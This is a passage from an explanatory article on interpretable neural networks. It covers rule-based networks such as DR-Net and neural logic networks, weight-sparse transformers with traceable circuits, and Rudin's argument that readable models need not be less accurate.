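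In all three models, every correct answer depended on at least one of the neurons found. A single neuron can produce much of this result, so it doesn't establish that the neurons explain nearly all of the models' arithmetic. Replacing one neuron in an early layer of the larger Qwen2 model reduced its accuracy from 100% to 3% on one group of problems and to 0% on another. Such a drop shows that the model depends on the neuron, but not how the model computes its answers.

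Sovrano and colleagues claim only that the neurons are necessary for certain answers. A rule such as "replacing this neuron changes the answer when the first number is divisible by 3" is a tested causal claim, which few of the other methods provide. It leaves open what the neuron computes and how the model combines it with other neurons to reach an answer. The method also depends on someone thinking of the right conditions, which is easier for arithmetic than for most of what language models do.

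## Networks trained so that each neuron is a rule

Sovrano and colleagues had to search for rules because ordinary training lets a neuron compute anything that reduces the error. Developers can instead restrict a network before training so that every neuron becomes a rule. Nobody needs to extract the rules, and their fidelity is 100% because they are the model. But the restriction may reduce accuracy, and the rules may still be too long to read.

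### Rules joined by "or"

*Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (Qiao, Wang and Lin, 2021) presents DR-Net, a two-layer network of this kind. Each neuron in the first layer becomes an if-then rule, and the output neuron outputs yes if at least one rule applies. All inputs are yes or no, so a number such as age becomes a series of questions, such as "at most 25?" and "at most 50?".

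A first-layer neuron calculates

y = Σ wᵢxᵢ − (sum of the positive weights) + 1

and is on only if y is exactly 1. This happens when every input with a positive weight is yes and every input with a negative weight is no. Each unmet condition lowers y by the size of its weight, so the formula is equivalent to

y = 1 − (total size of the weights on unmet conditions)

In the loan example, weights of 2 for a job, −3 for a past default and 0 for savings give the rule "job and no past default". If savings had a weight of 1, as in the original loan model, they would become a third condition, and an applicant with a job, no past default and no savings would no longer meet the rule. A reader can therefore ignore the sizes of the weights and look only at their signs. Within a single rule, every nonzero weight affects the result, unlike the weight on savings in the original model.

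The tradeoff is that each neuron can compute only "and". One ordinary neuron can represent "2 of {A, C, F}", but DR-Net needs three. For "10 of 20" it would need 184,756, far more than the 50 neurons Qiao and colleagues used.

### Training with yes/no choices

Training by small corrections relies on the slope of each neuron's output, and a neuron that is either on or off has no usable slope. Qiao and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator. The network calculates its answers with the on/off outputs, but the training program calculates the corrections as if each neuron had output y, its value before the on/off step.

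Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.6 for a job and −0.4 for a past default, and the data include a borrower with a job and a default who repaid. The borrower fails the condition of having no past default, so y is 0.6 and the neuron is off. If no other rule covers this borrower, the network gives the wrong answer. The program then makes a correction to raise y, which moves the weight on the default from −0.4 toward zero. If many borrowers like this one repaid, the condition gradually disappears from the rule. The program makes no correction when y is below zero, so only cases that come fairly close to meeting a rule can change it.

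Weights seldom reach exactly zero by themselves, and even a tiny weight counts as a condition. Each weight therefore has a switch that can remove it, and the program learns the probability that the switch is on. Similar switches decide which rules the output neuron uses. The program minimizes

error + λ × (expected number of rules + expected number of conditions) / number of first-layer neurons

where λ again expresses how much brevity is worth. Training alternates between the layers, first improving the conditions while the choice of rules stays fixed, then choosing among the rules while the conditions stay fixed.

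The table compares DR-Net with a six-layer network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The approximate number of rules is calculated from the published totals.

| Data | DR-Net | Deep network | Random forest | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope signals | 84.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 18 | 5.2 |
| Income | 83.0% | 84.3% | 82.6% | 6 | 13.5 |
| Home-equity credit | 69.7% | 70.6% | 70.3% | 2 | 6.3 |

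Qiao and colleagues report that DR-Net's accuracy was within three percentage points of both opaque models on these data and on a fourth set about house prices. On the credit data, which are the most favorable to readable models, another rule-learning program reached 68.7% with little more than one rule of about two conditions. The standard errors for that program and for the deep network are over three points, too large to tell which is better.

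The income rules are harder to read because there are six of them with 13 or 14 conditions each, or about 80 in total. A program limited to three conditions per rule used about 13 in total, but its accuracy was 79.4%, 3.6 percentage points lower than DR-Net's. Qiao and colleagues measured simplicity by counting rules and conditions and did not test the rules on readers.

### Neurons for "and", "or" and "not"

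Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, avoid on/off outputs during training by letting neurons calculate with probabilities. An "and" neuron multiplies one factor for each input:

output = a × Π (1 − |w| × chance that the condition is unmet)

Weights lie between −1 and 1. A negative weight means "not", and the size of a weight is the probability that the rule needs the condition. Suppose that halfway through training the weights are 0.80 for a job, −0.65 for a past default and 0.15 for savings, and that a is 1. An applicant with a job and a clean record but no savings gets 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. An applicant with a job, a default and savings gets 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

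The bias a allows for relevant facts that the data don't include. It is the probability that the conclusion holds when all the visible conditions are met. If nine out of ten borrowers with a job and no past default repay, a is 0.9 for the rule that predicts repayment, and the remaining tenth fail to repay for reasons the lender hasn't recorded. An "or" neuron combines the rules:

output = 1 − (1 − o) × Π (1 − w × chance that the rule applies)

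The bias o is the probability that the answer is yes when no rule applies. A reader therefore gets an estimate of how reliable each rule is and how much the rules together leave out.

These formulas are smooth, so ordinary training works without a straight-through estimator. But multiplying many numbers below 1 gives a result close to zero. Twenty factors of 0.5 come to less than one in a million, and the corrections to the weights become similarly tiny. Perreault and colleagues start with 128 candidate rules and, after each pass through the data, assign new random weights to any that have stopped learning.

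After training, a program rounds every weight to −1, 0 or 1. The weights in the example could become 1, −1 and 0, which encode the loan rule. The program tries the possible values for one weight at a time and keeps the one with the least error on all the training data. For the income data, with about 47,000 adjustable numbers and 26,000 training cases, this could take over a billion evaluations. Rounding at a fixed threshold is much faster and lost only about one point of F1 on average, so the slow method may not be worth the extra time.

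### Recovering rules that are already known

Perreault and colleagues first tested their neural networks on Boolean networks, which biologists use as simplified models of how genes switch each other on and off. One rule might be that gene 3 is on at the next step if gene 1 is on and gene 2 is off. The true rules are known, so the researchers could check whether the neural network had found them, as well as how well it predicted.

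The experiments used four published models with 10 to 15 genes and 23 to 54 rules. Trained on 40% of all possible states, the networks predicted every new case correctly and recovered all the rules except redundant or equivalent ones. For a 15-gene model of a flowering plant, 8% of the states was enough.

One rival method trained an ordinary network and then extracted rules from it. With 8% of the data, it did better than the logic networks on both smaller models (96.6% against 92.4%, and 98.8% against 91.6%). With 16%, it still did better on one of them. But on the two larger models, where building the rules into the network made the most difference, its extraction step didn't finish within the five-hour limit.

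In one run with too little data, a logic network merged two true rules about yeast genes into one by dropping their last conditions. The merged rule also applied in cases where it shouldn't. A reader would have had no reason to doubt it, since it was shorter than the rules it replaced.

### Medical and industrial data

The next table gives F1 scores, out of 100, on new cases. RRL is a similar logic network whose last layer adds up weighted votes from its rules. The opaque model is XGBoost, another combination of decision trees, so the results don't include an ordinary neural network.

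| Data | Logic network: F1 | Rules | Conditions per rule | RRL: F1 | RRL: rules | XGBoost: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 8 | 3.0 | 100 | 314 | 99.9 |
| Chess endgame | 99.3 | 9 | 5.6 | 99.5 | 462 | 99.3 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1 | 7 | 2.5 | 98.9 | 35 | 99.0 |
| Wine | 94.4 | 29 | 5.5 | 95.6 | 39 | 98.2 |
| Exactly two of six | 79.2 | 19 | 5.7 | 95.3 | 101 | 87.9 |
| Income | 65.4 | 69 | 22.5 | 80.3 | 2,855 | 70.5 |
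| Balance scale | 57.5 | 94 | 12.1 | 73.9 | 692 | 66.9 |

(RRL's ten-point lead over XGBoost on income is surprisingly large. The two scores may average the classes in different ways.)

In tic-tac-toe, the network had to classify final boards by whether X had won, and it learned exactly the eight winning lines. RRL was equally accurate but used hundreds of rules. However, even a perfect set of rules can change from run to run. In an early test, another logic network replaced the rules for the two diagonals with rules that X wins if a given diagonal contains no O.

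The kidney data cover 400 patients. Perreault and colleagues merged the rules from five training runs and found that four of them classified every patient correctly. One classifies a patient as having chronic kidney disease if the urine or blood tests show albumin, hemoglobin is below 14.9 and packed cell volume is below 48.3. Another classifies anyone with diabetes as having the disease. A doctor would know at once that this is false in general and must reflect which patients are in the data, but the perfect score does not reveal the problem. The researchers calculated that score on the same patients they used to choose the rules, and they warn against treating it as proof that the rules are exact.

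The industrial example is detecting attacks on computer networks. The logic network learned 24 rules from about 126,000 connections and reached an F1 of 99.7 on them. An established rule-finding method that doesn't use neural networks needed 37 rules and scored 95.9. On a test set that included 16 new types of attack, the older method did better, scoring 84.8 against the logic network's 81.4. The rule counts aren't quite comparable, because one rule in the logic network can contain groups of alternatives, and the older method would need a separate rule for each combination. Two groups of four alternatives, for example, would take 16 rules.

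### Other ways to build in rules

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, divide networks with built-in rules into four groups:

- **Logical operators as neurons:** each neuron computes "and", "or" or another logical operation. The survey puts DR-Net and RRL here, and Perreault's networks fit the same description.
- **Logic-inspired constraints:** the neurons are ordinary, but training pushes them toward on/off outputs and few inputs. A program then writes out a truth table for each neuron and converts it into a formula.
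- **Rule generation networks:** one part of the network puts together antecedents, and another part judges what follows from them.
- **Interpretable neural trees:** the network sends each input down the branches of a tree, often along several branches at once with different weights.

The second group still needs an extraction step, but training makes that step easier. Language models with mostly zero weights also limit the number of connections, but their neurons don't have to behave like logical operators.

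### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that the aim was to give each neuron a few dozen connections instead of thousands, so that people could trace what it does.

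The researchers then looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a model that can still do a given task. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. To find each circuit, a program learned which parts of the model it could freeze at their average values without making the answers much worse. These were again yes/no choices, which the program trained with a trick like DR-Net's. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models equally good at predicting code.

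The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another distinguishes double from single. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. This is nearly a rule that a string ends with the same mark that opened it. But the circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses only nine of them. Some parts of the circuit also have other meanings in other text.

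A second circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, is less like a rule. The model marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. In a simplified version, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on the same lists. Someone who had seen only short lists would have described the model with the rule "if two brackets are open, close two", which would have failed to predict what it did on long ones.

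The researchers chose tasks whose circuits looked simple, yet each of the three circuits they studied closely still took about a day of one person's work. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. It remains difficult to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers have also begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with connections that translate between the two, but the results are preliminary.

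*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights in such models can be explained. It examines Gao's coding model, two story-writing models (one sparse and one ordinary) and, for further comparison, the ordinary language model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed, a much larger fraction than in the ordinary ones. The paper also counts zeros as trivially interpretable, which inflates the overall share. If 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, 99.9% count as interpretable before any nonzero weight is tested. Even if every weight were explained, the reader would still have to work out how the weights combine.

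### Whether readable models must be less accurate

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, published in a journal in 2019, is the best-known early argument that accurate models need not be opaque. Rudin called it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. In one example, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offenses predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a secret scoring system that US courts use.

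The case for a trade-off starts from the fact that the best set of short rules can't fit the training data better than the best model of any kind, because a restriction can only remove options. Rudin answered that many models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, so some of them are likely to be readable. Readable models also help developers find faults in the data, as the rule about diabetes does.

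Results since then support Rudin on some tabular datasets. On the credit data, two rules did about as well as a deep network, and logic networks matched XGBoost on tic-tac-toe and chess with fewer than ten rules. On the wine and telescope signal data, the readable models were three or four points behind. On the income data, DR-Net came close to the deep network only with rules of 13 or 14 conditions, so whether this result supports Rudin depends on whether rules that long count as readable.

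Two of the logic networks' worst results came on problems that have accurate, readable solutions, so they aren't evidence that a readable model has to be less accurate. The first is "exactly two of six", an artificial problem that Towell and Shavlik used, whose true rule fits in one sentence. A network that can only join "and" rules with "or" needs 15 rules of six conditions each to express it. The training method couldn't find them all, and Perreault's networks learned just over half. The second is the balance scale, which can be solved by multiplying weight by distance on each side and comparing the results, but this solution can't be written as a short list of rules.

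Rudin's claim was about tabular data, so the sparse transformers test a more ambitious version of it. Gao and colleagues found that, for models of a given size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had both smaller circuits and better predictions. A developer can therefore recover some of the lost ability by training a larger model.
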